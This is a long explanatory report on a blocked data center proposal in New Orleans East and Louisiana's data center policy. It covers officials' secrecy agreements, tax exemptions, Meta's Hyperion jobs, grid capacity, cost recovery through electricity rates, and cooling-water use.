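The landfill and the gas plant give residents of the East good reason to be suspicious, but it would take a citywide comparison to show that the East has received more unwanted projects than the rest of New Orleans.

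### Secrecy agreements

Two months after the vote, reporters gave opponents another reason for distrust. The Gulf States Newsroom, a group of public radio stations that includes WWNO, and Type Investigations (2026) found that at least 50 Louisiana officials had signed non-disclosure agreements with the state's economic development agency since Governor Jeff Landry took office in early 2024. The agreements forbid officials to reveal the details of a proposed project or even the company's name. No elected official had signed one with the agency in the previous governor's last four years.

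The count had risen to at least 54 by August. It includes 77 percent of the state Senate, according to KPEL. WRKF reported in *Gov. Jeff Landry personally signed an NDA with Meta* (2026) that Landry himself signed an agreement with a Meta subsidiary that made even its existence confidential.

In Shreveport, Abigail Whittington heard in November 2025 that a data center might be coming and asked the mayor and state legislators about it. They had all signed nondisclosure agreements, and none answered her. She learned in February that Amazon was planning a $12 billion project. In Rapides Parish, members of a development board signed nondisclosure agreements and then approved a data center at a public meeting with little discussion, according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026). Adun and Bradford Rosenberg feared that case-by-case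 approval would lead to something similar, with officials settling the terms in private before a public vote.

The investigation covers officials representing every parish, including New Orleans, but the published articles don't name any member of the New Orleans City Council. Nothing indicates that anyone signed an agreement about the Read Boulevard project either. The findings are a reason to demand openness from the council, but they are not evidence that it had a secret deal.

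Susan Bourgeois, who runs the state agency, says companies would not negotiate without confidentiality, partly because they don't want competitors to know their plans. But West Feliciana Parish attracted a $10 billion data center without confidentiality agreements and put the contracts online. Steven Procopio, who heads a nonpartisan government watchdog in Louisiana, says the agreements can be legitimate but should be the exception.

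Bourgeois also said communities that don't want data centers should pass rules against them before a company arrives. Bruce Hamilton, who directs a free-speech law clinic at Tulane University, replied that residents can't be expected to foresee every new industry. New Orleans roughly followed Bourgeois's advice, but only after a developer had written to the neighbors.

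## The case for building data centers

The people who wanted to build a data center in New Orleans East barely argued for it in public. James Ramsey III, the chief executive of MS Solar Grid Data, said the council's action had killed the project and shown the world that the city could not tell the difference between "a toxic waste dump and a building with computers in it". The remark appears in the news aggregator Ground News's summary of the story WTOP carried and other coverage, which does not identify the reporter he spoke to.

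Ramsey had a point if the building was as modest as the company suggested. The company described it as a prefabricated office building for computers and advertised solar-powered data centers. It also promised 30 to 40 permanent jobs, according to Canal Street Beat. Houses on the same two plots would have provided no permanent jobs. Jason Hughes, the district's council member, told the meeting that the council was "committed to meaningful development in District E", WWNO reported. Supporters of the project said the council had voted against jobs and prosperity, according to WRNO.

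But the company left out the details that would have made these claims persuasive. The claim about solar power came from its website's description of what it aimed to build, not from a plan for Read Boulevard. Servers also run all night, so the site would have needed large batteries or power from the grid. Canal Street Beat did not say when the company promised the jobs or what kind they were. Ramsey could have answered the fears about his building by publishing its size and how much power it would use.

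### Why Louisiana wants data centers

The state government made a much fuller case in June 2026, when Governor Jeff Landry argued in the Louisiana Office of the Governor's *Executive Order Number 26-058* that Louisiana has the affordable energy, infrastructure and workers that AI companies need. He also called data centers a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" for rural communities that investors have long overlooked. This argument is stronger for Richland Parish than for New Orleans, a city with limited land.

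Louisiana's main incentive for data centers is a sales tax exemption. State law (*RS 47:305.73*) exempts approved data centers from state and local sales tax on servers, software, cooling equipment, backup generators and building materials. The exemption also covers replacements and upgrades, which matters because companies replace servers often.

To qualify for the state's tax exemption, the operator must swear that the project will create at least 50 permanent jobs in Louisiana, and must intend to invest at least $200 million between July 2024 and July 2029. The state then signs a 20-year agreement, which it can renew for another ten years. The agreement must allow officials to cancel the exemption and collect the unpaid tax if the operator breaks its promises, but the law does not require them to do so. A report covered by Biz New Orleans criticized the law for having no wage standards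 or automatic penalties.

The New Orleans East project would have created 30 to 40 jobs, fewer than the minimum for a sales tax exemption. MS Solar Grid Data would therefore probably have had to pay sales tax on its servers. Nobody seems to have made this argument for the project at the time.

The law began as a rebate on cable for rural broadband. Legislators rewrote it in a few weeks in 2024 to subsidize data centers, according to the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a research group. Josh Fleig, an official at the state's economic development agency, told Business Report that Louisiana had no such incentive, so it moved quickly to become competitive. Landry later thanked the legislature for tax changes that helped win Meta's project, according to the Louisiana Office of the Governor's *Landry Says Investment ‘A Game Changer for Our State’*.

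Fleig makes a serious argument. Fortune (2026) reported in May that at least 36 states offer data centers tax breaks. A state without one may therefore lose projects to its neighbors. But if every state offers a similar break, none gains much of an advantage and the companies keep the tax savings.

Louisiana also tries to approve projects quickly. Entergy, for example, wants fast-track approval for ten gas plants to supply Meta, and opponents have gone to court (Arbaje, 2026, *As Entergy pushes to fast-track 10 new gas plants for Meta*).

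Landry's order added conditions to the tax exemption. Companies must commit to paying for the power plants and lines they need, training workers, contributing to local taxes and using water efficiently. The order sets no minimum for jobs or local taxes, and leaves the criteria to the economic development agency, which also works to attract the companies.

### Jobs at Hyperion

Meta's Hyperion data center in Richland Parish is the best available test of the economic promises. In 2024, the state agency Louisiana Economic Development announced it as a $10 billion project with at least 500 permanent jobs. The cost passed $50 billion in July 2026 (Fortune, 2026), and the number of permanent jobs rose to about 1,000, according to the agency's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*.

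The table compares those announcements with a smaller project that Applied Digital plans in Rapides Parish, which Audacy describes in *Controversy not stopping more than $35 billion worth of data centers*. It also gives the statewide totals from Louisiana Economic Development's *Louisiana Leading the Next Generation of Data Centers*.

| Project | Investment | Construction workers at peak | Permanent jobs | Permanent jobs per $1 billion |
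|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperion, 2024 plan | $10 billion | 5,000 | 500 | 50 |
| Hyperion, 2026 plan | $50 billion | 7,500 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Applied Digital, Rapides Parish | $3.6 billion | 1,000* | 200 | 56 |
| Louisiana data centers, state total | $81.6 billion | 11,750 | 2,025 | 25 |

*Applied Digital gives a total for construction jobs, not a peak.

Meta's planned investment grew fivefold while the number of promised permanent jobs only doubled, so the plan now amounts to about $50 million per permanent job. All these figures are promises from the companies and the agency that recruited them, and Meta's data center, Hyperion, is still under construction.

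Jobs per dollar can be misleading, though, because Meta is spending its own money, and a parish might reasonably welcome 1,000 jobs whatever they cost the company. Jobs per acre matter more for a city short of land. Hyperion's original site covers 2,250 acres, so even the larger figure of 1,000 permanent jobs works out to one job for every 2.25 acres. This supports JP Morrell's argument that New Orleans should not give its scarce industrial land to huge data centers.

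Data center construction has brought business to Louisiana. Meta has signed contracts worth more than $1.6 billion with companies in the state, according to the state agency, which also expects 1,900 indirect jobs in the region. *Meta's $27 billion AI data center is causing chaos in small town* (Goldman, 2026) describes a couple preparing more than 1,600 tacos for workers at the site.

But the $1.6 billion in local contracts is only about 3 percent of the announced investment. Meta may sign more as work continues. Construction is typically the most lucrative phase, according to Axios' *Meta could be just the first of Louisiana data centers* (2025). A caterer who expands to feed 7,500 construction workers will have far fewer customers when only 1,000 permanent employees remain.

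National job figures look much better, partly because they count more kinds of work. PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that the data center industry supported 5.5 million American jobs in 2024. *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (Depp, 2026), an essay that otherwise defends data centers, notes that only about 1 million of these were direct jobs. The rest were at suppliers or depended on workers' spending. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, commissioned the estimate. The national total does not show how many jobs any particular project would create.

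### Taxes gained and given up

Meta pays tens of millions of dollars a year in taxes that support local schools, roads and police, according to Louisiana Economic Development. Construction has also raised sales tax revenue enough for Richland Parish schools to make record supplemental payments to teachers and staff. Much of that revenue probably comes from purchases the exemption does not cover, such as workers' meals and fuel.

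The best-known estimate of the tax revenue the public gives up on Meta's Louisiana data center is $3.3 billion, from a Sherwood News analysis cited in TechRadar's *Meta to receive over $3 billion in tax breaks*. The analysis multiplies about $35 billion of spending on AI chips by Louisiana's combined state and local sales tax rate of 9.56 percent, according to Blackridge Research's *Meta Secures Tax Incentives for $10 Billion Louisiana Data Center in US*.

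The exemption's $3.3 billion cost averages $165 million a year over 20 years, more than the tens of millions Meta pays directly. That is $6.6 million for each of the 500 permanent jobs in the original plan, or $2.2 million per job if the state's estimate of 1,000 indirect jobs is included. The cost could be higher because Meta has since expanded the project and the exemption also covers replacement chips.

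These calculations leave out the taxes that workers and suppliers pay. They also assume that Louisiana could have collected the money. If Meta would have gone to another state without the exemption, Louisiana gave up no revenue. ITEP criticizes the tax break but also says that it brought Meta to Louisiana, which weakens ITEP's case on this point. The state may still have offered more than it needed to, and it still has to pay for the roads and services a project requires.

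Louisiana passed its data center tax rebate without knowing what it would cost. The revenue table in the Louisiana Legislative Fiscal Office's *Sales and Use Tax Rebate for Data Centers* (2024) lists only "decrease" for each of the next five years. According to the report that Biz New Orleans covered, the office said the state could lose tens of millions of dollars or more a year, with a similar effect on local revenue.

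The state revenue department still says it cannot estimate the incentive's cost, according to Nolan Mckendry of The Center Square, a news service. Mckendry also found a projection of $1.68 billion for the data center equipment exemption in fiscal year 2026. But the same figures imply a cost of about $1.3 billion in 2023, before the incentive existed. Most of the $1.68 billion must be for something else, so it is not a usable estimate of what data centers cost the state.

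States with more data centers show how quickly the cost can grow:

- **Texas:** The state comptroller expects the exemption to cost $3.2 billion over two years, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), which considers even that a likely underestimate. Governor Greg Abbott has recommended ending it, as reported in The Texas Tribune's *Abbott recommends sweeping data center regulation, including eliminating sales tax exemption* (2026).
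- **Georgia:** A University of Georgia study expects one exemption to cost more than $700 million a year from 2027, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). The same exemption had cost just over $1 billion in total since 2018.
- **Virginia:** The state gives up $1.9 billion a year, according to Fortune.

Property taxes might make up some of the loss. The state says data centers stay on local tax rolls for decades, but their servers lose value quickly. The Louisiana Association of Business and Industry, a business lobby, commissioned a proposal that would give computing equipment an economic life of three years for tax purposes, according to Business Report's *As data centers proliferate, Louisiana is rethinking how to tax them*. A parish would then maintain its tax revenue only if the owner kept buying new servers, which would be exempt from sales tax.

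The exemption also gives New Orleans a reason to care about zoning, because the statute waives local as well as state sales tax and contains no requirement for local consent. If a large data center qualified, the City Council might be unable to refuse the tax break, but it could still use zoning to prevent construction.

### Traffic around Hyperion

Construction jobs also bring traffic. The 600 percent rise in vehicle crashes that WTOP reported near Hyperion means there were seven times as many as before. The percentage may exaggerate the danger because the roads are rural and may have had few crashes before, and WTOP did not give the crash counts.

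Holly Ridge Elementary School closed its front playground indefinitely after three nearby crashes involving construction vehicles, according to Futurism's *Delta Blues*. A fourth grader there described a truck hitting the school gate.

This is a serious harm to Richland Parish, but it is weak evidence against the New Orleans East project. The prefabricated building that MS Solar Grid Data planned on two plots would have needed far fewer trucks, for much less time, than a campus with thousands of construction workers.

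### Do bans only move data centers elsewhere?

People will keep streaming films and using AI after a city bans data centers, so companies will build them elsewhere. Depp argues that the city then loses the investment, the tax revenue and any influence over the design, while its residents still use the services and may still help pay for the regional grid. Depp would prefer local governments to hold data centers to the same rules on noise, traffic and distance from neighbors as comparable industries.

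Nicholas Mattei, who teaches at Tulane University, told The Tulane Hullabaloo that demand "needs to be met by some computational power somewhere". But he thought Louisiana was an odd place for data centers because it is not on a main route for much of the country's data infrastructure.

MS Solar Grid Data's plan to build in another parish fits the argument, although WRNO did not report which parish. The company would have had options, since St. Charles Parish rejected a moratorium and Rapides Parish is competing for data centers, according to Rapides Parish Journal's *Louisiana's data center boom reaches new heights* (2026).

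But Depp also explains that higher prices and longer waits can lead developers to use less power or abandon a project. A ban in one city will hardly affect the industry's costs, but bans in many places could. By August 2026, New York had imposed a one-year pause on permits for its largest data centers, and Abbott had ordered a freeze on approvals for data centers seeking to connect to the Texas grid. Enough measures like these could reduce the number of data centers as well as change where they are built.

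The New Orleans council wanted to keep data centers out of places where it thought they would do harm. Reducing demand was never its stated aim. Zoning exists to decide what belongs where, and the state accepts this in principle. Louisiana Economic Development tells the public that "local governments retain authority over land use" and that data centers go on land already zoned for commercial use. The plots near Read Boulevard were zoned for houses, so the project did not fit the state's own description of a suitable site.

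This defense supports a ban near homes better than it supports a citywide ban. The Deep South Center for Environmental Justice, for example, objected to data centers "too close to residential areas". A city that bans data centers everywhere has to show that none of its land is suitable, even for a small data center in an office building.

A ban can also push data centers into places where residents have less power to refuse them. Nathaniel Rich, who teaches environmental studies at Tulane, told the Hullabaloo that very poor, remote places are suddenly having a "gold rush". People living beside Meta's Hyperion data center could repeat Hughes's warning about backyards to New Orleans residents who use Facebook.

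The objection is much weaker where the new host wants the project and can bargain over its terms. In West Feliciana Parish, the developer Hut 8 committed $16 million to upgrade the water system and is designing its cooling to reuse water, according to Mckendry. Parish President Kenny Havard said the project would never have happened without that cooling system.

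## Electricity: whether the city could supply it and who would pay

The planners who studied data centers for New Orleans worried most about electricity. They feared that a large data center might need more power than the city's utility could supply, and that other customers might have to help pay for it. These are separate problems, because a utility can have enough power for a data center and still make other customers pay part of the cost of supplying it.

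### How a large customer gets power

A developer who wants power for a large new building applies to Entergy New Orleans, which reviews the expected load and tells the developer whether it can supply it. The city's Department of Safety and Permits at most checks that Entergy has written a letter confirming its plans for the new customer, according to the New Orleans City Planning Commission.

The utility prepares for some growth every year. Downtown and some commercial and industrial areas have spare capacity, but most residential areas lack the equipment to serve a large new customer. The site near Read Boulevard might therefore have needed new lines or a substation.

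Entergy New Orleans's review covers whether it can serve the building, not whether other customers would be better off. The company has a reason to want large customers, since regulated utilities generally earn a profit on the plants and lines they build. Drew Marsh, the chief executive of its parent company, Entergy, told investors in July 2026 that he hoped to address the city's concerns and get the moratorium lifted, according to StatementDog's transcript of the call, *安特吉 (ETR) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). The planners want the Council Utilities Regulatory Office, the council staff who oversee Entergy New Orleans, to review each data center's power needs too.

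### The council's power over rates

The City Council can do more about electricity than most city councils because it regulates the city's electric utility. The city charter gives the council the power of "supervision, regulation, and control" over utilities in New Orleans, according to the New Orleans City Council's *Resolution and Order Directing Supplemental Filings and Extending the Procedural Schedule* (2026). In Louisiana's other 63 parishes, the Louisiana Public Service Commission, an elected body of five, regulates private electric companies.

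New Orleans controls both zoning and electric rates. A typical American city can use zoning to refuse a data center, but a state commission sets the data center's electric rate. The New Orleans council could approve a data center on the condition that it pay a rate covering all the costs it caused, and could stop Entergy New Orleans from charging other customers for equipment that only the data center needed.

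The council can also protect customers through its authority to regulate Entergy, which weakens the electricity argument for a total ban. That may not reassure residents of New Orleans East, since the council used the same authority in 2018 to approve Entergy's gas plant in Michoud over their objections.

The council also has no control over wholesale power markets. Entergy New Orleans belongs to MISO, the organization that runs the grid and the wholesale market in much of the central United States. According to Entergy New Orleans' long-range supply plan, the *2024 Integrated Resource Plan* (2024), federal regulators approved changes to MISO's rules in 2022 despite the company's protest.

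### What 5 and 20 megawatts amount to

In July the planners proposed limits of 5 megawatts for a small data center and 20 megawatts for a medium one. Megawatts measure how fast a building uses electricity. To find how much it uses in a year, multiply by the 8,760 hours in a year and by the average share of its capacity that it uses:

megawatts × 8,760 × share of capacity used = megawatt-hours per year

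A 5-megawatt data center that averages 80 percent of its capacity uses 35,040 megawatt-hours a year (5 megawatts × 8,760 hours × 0.8). The 80 percent is an assumption, but it is reasonable for servers that run all night. Entergy New Orleans expects its industrial customers to average about 86 percent of their peak use.

The table also uses a round figure of 1,200 kilowatt-hours a month for a Louisiana household's electricity use. It compares each load with Entergy New Orleans's 2023 summer peak of 1,208 megawatts, the highest since at least 2010. The last row is the 2,000-megawatt campus that Meta first planned in Richland Parish, according to Utility Dive.

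| Data center | Electricity per year (MWh) | Equivalent households | Share of New Orleans's peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 5 MW | 35,040 | 2,400 | 0.4% |
| Medium, 20 MW | 140,160 | 9,700 | 1.7% |
| Hyperion as first planned, 2,000 MW | 14,016,000 | 973,000 | 166% |

A medium data center using 20 megawatts would add less than 2 percent to the city's peak demand. But it would add more than the utility expected from all growth between 2026 and 2032, when it forecast that its peak would rise by only 13 megawatts. The data center would also use about a third as much electricity as all the city's industrial customers bought in 2023.

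Five data centers at 20 megawatts each would add about 8 percent to peak demand, so a limit on each building does not by itself limit the total effect on the grid.

Hyperion is far larger than anything the planners would allow in New Orleans. Entergy is building ten gas plants for it with a capacity of more than 7,000 megawatts, nearly six times New Orleans's peak demand, according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s Need for Gas Power Boosts Entergy Spending by $14 Billion* (2026). The first three plants will have 2,262 megawatts, according to Energy Central's *Entergy CEO expects data centers to drive 13% near-term annual sales growth*. Entergy raised its four-year spending plan by nearly a third, to $57 billion, mainly to build plants for Meta.

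Residents who cited Hyperion in January were right that a data center can overwhelm a city's power supply. But a 20-megawatt data center would be a hundredth the size of Meta's first plan for Hyperion, so Hyperion is weak evidence of whether New Orleans could power one.

### Could New Orleans supply it?

Entergy New Orleans has about 1,260 megawatts of generating capacity, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Entergy New Orleans*. The utility cannot plan to use all of it, because MISO requires utilities to hold a reserve in case plants fail or demand is higher than expected. The required reserve for the summer of 2024 was 9 percent.

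In its 2024 plan, the utility forecast a 2026 peak of 1,116 megawatts. Adding 9 percent brings the requirement to 1,216 megawatts, which leaves about 44 megawatts to spare, enough for two medium data centers. But the forecast assumes normal weather. If demand reached 1,208 megawatts, as it did in the summer of 2023, the requirement would be 1,317 megawatts, more than the company has.

This calculation is rough because MISO measures each utility's load at the moment when the whole region's demand peaks and counts plants at less than their full capacity. The forecast may also be too low, since the utility's previous plan underestimated the peak by 4 or 5 percent in each of three years, even after adjusting for weather.

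The company expects to sell more energy into the regional market than it buys for about a decade. But by 2037 it expects to be more than 100 megawatts short of the capacity it needs in winter, and by 2044 the shortfall could exceed 800 megawatts as old plants close and demand grows. Winter demand is harder to meet because MISO requires a 27.4 percent reserve in that season, so a 20-megawatt data center would require about 25 megawatts of capacity.

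The city could probably supply one medium data center today, but it would then need new power plants slightly sooner. The utility assumes that planning and building a plant takes at least four years, so it would need to know early about any larger project.

A data center needs reliable power lines as well as enough power plants. On August 21 and 22, 2026, storms cut off more than 14,000 customers in New Orleans, some for over a day, according to the Alliance for Affordable Energy's *New Orleans kicks off energy planning process and Entergy responds* (2026). Entergy blamed fallen trees and lightning that damaged poles and lines. A month earlier, council members had asked the company about persistent outages in New Orleans East.

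These outages make it harder to win support for a data center in the East, though they don't show that the city is short of electricity. People whose lights keep going out will resent a nearby data center whose servers get priority. But a large customer that needs reliable power may pay for stronger lines that other people also use. Marsh said this was happening around Meta's site, where new lines also give existing ones a backup route. Whether it would happen around Read Boulevard depends on which lines the data center used and who paid for them.

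Even with a ban, data centers elsewhere in Louisiana could raise New Orleans's electricity costs. MISO divides its territory into zones, and New Orleans shares one with Entergy's customers in the rest of the state. Entergy Louisiana, the sister company that serves Hyperion, expects its peak demand to rise from 9,872 megawatts in 2026 to 13,915 in 2030. If new power plants did not keep up with demand, capacity in the zone could become more expensive. The higher price would affect New Orleans little while its utility had spare capacity, but much more once the utility ran short.

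### How costs reach other customers

A utility that builds a power plant or power line usually pays for it upfront, then recovers the cost plus a profit from customers over decades. In states where regulated utilities face little competition, a utility can recover the cost through all its customers' bills even if it built the equipment for a single large customer, according to S&P Global.

Suppose that Entergy New Orleans had to add 20 megawatts of capacity for a medium data center. In its 2024 plan it estimated that a 129-megawatt gas plant, almost the same size as the one in Michoud, would cost $1,998 per kilowatt. The data center's share would be about $40 million, not including the connection to the grid. The costs could then reach other customers as follows:

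1. The utility builds the capacity and expects it to last 30 years.
2. The data center signs a contract for a shorter period, say 15 years, and pays its full share during that time.
3. It leaves when the contract ends, with roughly half the cost, or $20 million, still unpaid.
4. The council lets the utility recover the rest from the remaining customers.

A plant or line that loses the customer it was built for before its costs are recovered is called a stranded asset. Entergy (2026) reports about 209,000 customers in New Orleans, so the unpaid $20 million would cost them an average of $96 each, before interest and profit. If the data center failed after five years with no penalty for leaving early, the unpaid cost would be about $33 million.

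The example may be too pessimistic for New Orleans. If the utility will be hundreds of megawatts short by the 2040s, it could use 20 megawatts that a data center no longer needed. Other customers would then pay for a plant they used, although perhaps not the one they would have chosen.

That defense is weaker for Hyperion. The ten plants will have more than 7,000 megawatts of capacity, about 70 percent of Entergy Louisiana's peak demand in 2026. If Meta left, ordinary growth in demand could not quickly use that much.

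Marsh told investors that Meta pays all the added costs of serving it "during the life of the contract", along with a standard rate that includes some of the system's fixed costs. If that is correct, other customers are well protected while the contract lasts. But his statement does not cover any debt that remains on the plants afterwards.

Existing customers may also have to pay for a power plant before new customers arrive to share the cost. Entergy Louisiana wants to buy Cottonwood, an existing gas plant, partly to serve steel mills, gas export terminals and other industry that will connect over several years. Marsh acknowledged that the main difficulty is timing, because the whole plant is for sale now and many of those customers will come later, but he said waiting for a new plant would cost more.

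It can be hard to prove which customer made a power plant necessary. In June, Entergy Louisiana (2026) defended what appears to be the same purchase, saying no single customer was behind it. The company had forecast a shortage starting in 2027 in a plan it submitted in May 2023, before Meta announced its data center. This is good evidence that Meta did not create the original need, but Meta could still have made the shortage worse. To find out, a regulator would have to compare the utility's plans with and without the data center.

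### How a large customer can lower bills

A data center can also reduce other people's bills. Many of a utility's costs, such as those for poles, lines and existing plants, barely change when it sells a little more electricity. If a new customer pays part of those fixed costs and adds few new ones, everyone else pays less.

Entergy New Orleans has asked the council to let it spend another $400 million strengthening the grid against storms, a fixed cost that a new data center would help pay. If the council spread the cost evenly over every megawatt-hour, a 20-megawatt data center would pay about 2.4 percent, or $9.5 million, based on the city's 2023 electricity sales. If it divided the cost by peak demand, the data center would pay about 1.6 percent, or $6.5 million. Other customers would save an average of $31 to $46 each over the full repayment period.

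The data center would also help pay other fixed costs, so the total saving could be much larger. But $9.5 million is less than half of the $20 million that other customers could have to pay if a data center left halfway through a plant's life. A large customer is therefore a better deal when the utility already has the capacity to serve it, as Entergy New Orleans may have for one medium data center.

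Entergy makes the same argument on a much larger scale. According to Utility Dive, Marsh estimated that the company's data center contracts would cover about $5 billion of fixed costs that residential customers would otherwise pay. He put the benefit at more than $5 per customer per month.

New Orleans residents are unlikely to get any of that money. Entergy says the $5 billion will go to 2.3 million customers in Arkansas, Louisiana and Mississippi. Its utilities in those states have almost exactly that many customers without counting Entergy New Orleans, the separate company that serves the city and sets its rates with the council.

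The estimate is also a forecast by Entergy, which profits from the contracts. At exactly $5 a month, 2.3 million customers would take 36 years to save $5 billion, so Entergy must be assuming either a larger monthly saving or very long contracts. Hyperion is still under construction, so no one can yet check the forecast against customers' bills.

Data centers can, in principle, lower other customers' bills by helping to pay fixed costs, so opponents are wrong if they say that data centers must raise bills. Entergy overstates the savings if it counts that contribution without subtracting whatever other customers might owe after the contracts end.

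### Special rates for large customers

Regulators try to get the savings without the risk by creating special rates for very large customers, often called large-load tariffs. Their terms vary, but they commonly include:

- a contract long enough to pay for most or all of the new equipment
- a minimum bill, which the customer owes even if it uses much less power than it asked for
- a fee for leaving early
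- a deposit or guarantee in case the customer goes bankrupt
- payment in advance for lines and substations that only the customer needs

In the example of the $40 million share of a gas plant, a fee equal to the unpaid cost would prevent the loss if the data center left early. A 30-year contract would also prevent it if the customer stayed in business for all 30 years. A minimum bill alone would not help after a 15-year contract ended.

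By late June 2026, 20 states had approved at least one such rate and nine more were considering proposals, according to figures from the Edison Electric Institute, the utilities' trade group, that S&P Global reported. But it found that most states, including the southeastern states that Entergy serves, had no effective safeguards to make developers, rather than other customers, pay.

Entergy replies that it protects customers through its contracts and a public promise it calls Fair Share Plus. Its finance chief, Kimberly Fontan, told investors that S&P Global Ratings, which assesses the risk that companies will fail to repay their lenders, had highlighted the promise and said Entergy was in a good position to benefit from data centers. That assessment is compatible with S&P Global's criticism of the states, because a utility that can pass unpaid costs to households may be very safe for lenders.

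A contract can protect customers as well as a general rate can, and regulators can tailor it to one project. But the utility and the data center negotiate it first, often in private, and both want the project to go ahead. A mandatory rate sets minimum terms before negotiations begin. At the state level, the Louisiana Public Service Commission's (2026) February agenda included an item on non-binding guidelines for large customers.

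In July, the Alliance for Affordable Energy asked for special mandatory rates for large computing customers in New Orleans, which suggests that the city did not have them. It also asked for developers and utilities to bear their fair share of the costs and risks, and for regular public reports on how much power data centers use.

The Alliance also wants a data center's parent company to take part in regulatory proceedings. This matters because a large company can put a data center in a subsidiary with few other assets, and if the subsidiary fails, the utility may have nobody to collect from. This risk is greater with an obscure developer like MS Solar Grid Data than with Meta. Before spending money to serve such a customer, a utility would need a large deposit or a guarantee from someone able to pay.

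The Alliance also proposed requiring data centers to shut down in emergencies, which could reduce costs too. A utility has to build for the hours of highest demand, so a data center that agreed to stop using the grid during those hours might not need any new power plants. But operators dislike turning off servers, and many would switch to diesel generators, exposing neighbors to noise and exhaust.

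These rates remove much of the case against a 5- or 20-megawatt data center. The council has the authority to set them, and the sums involved would be in the tens of millions of dollars. The rates are less reassuring for a data center larger than the city's entire load, because misjudging its future could cost billions of dollars and no deposit is likely to cover all of it.

### What a New Orleans load study would have to show

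The council has a good opportunity to check these figures in Entergy New Orleans's next long-range plan. Its Climate Committee approved the schedule for the plan on August 26, 2026, and the first public meeting is due by November 18. The company updates the plan every three years and tests different forecasts of demand over 20 years. It could run those forecasts with no new data centers, with one at 5 or 20 megawatts, and with several.

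For supply, the study should include both a very hot summer and a very cold winter, since the city's winter peak reached 1,181 megawatts in 2018. It should also look at individual neighborhoods, because a 20-megawatt data center might connect easily downtown but need a new substation in New Orleans East. A citywide average would not show that difference, which matters most to a zoning decision.

To estimate the effect on bills, the company would have to compare the data center's total payments with the total cost of serving it, over the full life of any new equipment. The comparison should include a data center that stays for 30 years, one that leaves after 15, and one that uses half the power it asked for. It should also account for power plants the city would have needed anyway.

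If other customers paid no more in any of these cases, electricity would not be a good reason to ban data centers of that size. If they avoided higher bills only when the data center paid a deposit or signed a long contract, the council should adopt those terms before approving one. The case for a ban would be strong if bills rose even with those terms, or if the grid could not serve the data center reliably.

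The council should have its own advisers check the assumptions, because Entergy New Orleans will do the modeling and its parent company wants the moratorium lifted. Contract length is especially important, because a study that assumed every data center would stay for 30 years would find almost no risk of stranded assets.

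## Water, noise and air near homes

Everyone in New Orleans pays for electricity, but fan noise and diesel exhaust would mostly affect the people living closest to a data center. MS Solar Grid Data published no figures on water, noise or generators, so nobody could estimate these effects for the site near Read Boulevard. In July, city planners proposed allowing data centers of up to 20 megawatts, and a data center of that size is a fairer test of the complaints than Meta's Hyperion.

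### How water cools a data center

Servers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. In an open-loop system, water absorbs the heat and flows to a cooling tower, where some of it evaporates and carries the heat away. The operator has to replace this water, as well as water drained to limit mineral buildup. In a closed-loop system, the same liquid circulates through sealed pipes, and outdoor fans blow air across the pipes to cool it. This system needs little new water after it is first filled. But some data centers connect an indoor closed loop to an outdoor tower that evaporates water, so a developer's promise to use a closed loop doesn't guarantee low water use.

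Companies use evaporative cooling because it saves electricity. Without it, fans and refrigeration equipment need more power, and generating that power also uses water. According to ITIF's *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026), which cites Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, power plants use about 12 times as much water to supply data centers as the data centers use for cooling. At that ratio, a waterless cooling system that raised a data center's electricity use by more than about 8 percent would increase water use at power plants by more than it saved on site. The ratio may be too high for Louisiana, though, because it includes evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs and the state has little hydroelectric power.

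Closed-loop cooling would still be better for the city's water system, because a data center would probably use treated drinking water, while power plants mostly draw untreated water elsewhere. The developer would pay for the extra electricity that a closed loop needs. Under a 20-megawatt limit, running the fans would also leave less power for servers.

### Yearly water use at 20 megawatts

The industry measures water use in liters per kilowatt-hour of electricity the computers use. Amazon reported 0.12 liters for its data centers in 2025 and put the industry average at 0.84. Google's figure was 1.15, according to TechRadar's *Amazon reveals exactly how much water its data centers used last year*.

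A 20-megawatt data center's 140,160 megawatt-hours a year include power for cooling and other equipment. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, estimated that data centers serving AI use 1.145 units of electricity for every unit that reaches the computers. At the industry's average rate, the yearly water use is therefore:

140,160,000 kWh ÷ 1.145 × 0.84 liters = 102.8 million liters, or 27.2 million gallons

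The table shows the same calculation for Amazon's and Google's rates. It compares each result with the 54 billion gallons of water that the Sewerage and Water Board of New Orleans (SWBNO) produced in 2025, according to its *Quarterly Report on Operations* (2026).

| Rate | Liters per kWh | Gallons per year | Gallons per day | Share of the city's water production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 0.12 | 3.9 million | 10,600 | 0.007% |
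| Industry average | 0.84 | 27.2 million | 74,400 | 0.05% |
| Google | 1.15 | 37.2 million | 101,900 | 0.07% |

Companies report these rates themselves, and the rates are hard to compare because some companies count all the water they take in while others count only what they use up, according to *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, a comparison Amazon paid for. Seven of the twenty largest operators publish no rate. A data center in New Orleans might use more water than a company's worldwide average because the city's summers are long and hot.

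Opponents of data centers often cite much larger numbers. *NIMBY Opposition to Data Center Siting*, by the consulting firm BRG, says large data centers can use up to five million gallons of water a day, as much as about 50,000 people use at home. The 20-megawatt data center would use as much as about 740 people do at home. At the industry's average rate of water use, a data center's computers would have to draw about 940 megawatts around the clock to need five million gallons a day, so that figure describes a hyperscale data center.

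### Water use on the hottest days

A data center's yearly water use can make it look easier to supply than it is. Water systems have to meet demand on the hottest days, when data centers evaporate the most water and many communities have little spare capacity, according to *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026). The paper estimates that American data centers could need between 697 million and 1,451 million gallons a day of new water capacity through 2030. For comparison, New York City's supply averages about 1,000 million gallons a day.

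For typical users of public water, demand on the highest day is 1.5 to 2.5 times the average, according to *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026). For data centers, it is 3 to more than 30 times the average. Microsoft asked for up to 700,000 gallons a day for a data center in Wisconsin but expected it to average 23,000. The ratio is high partly because the average is low, as happens when a data center evaporates water for cooling only in hot weather.

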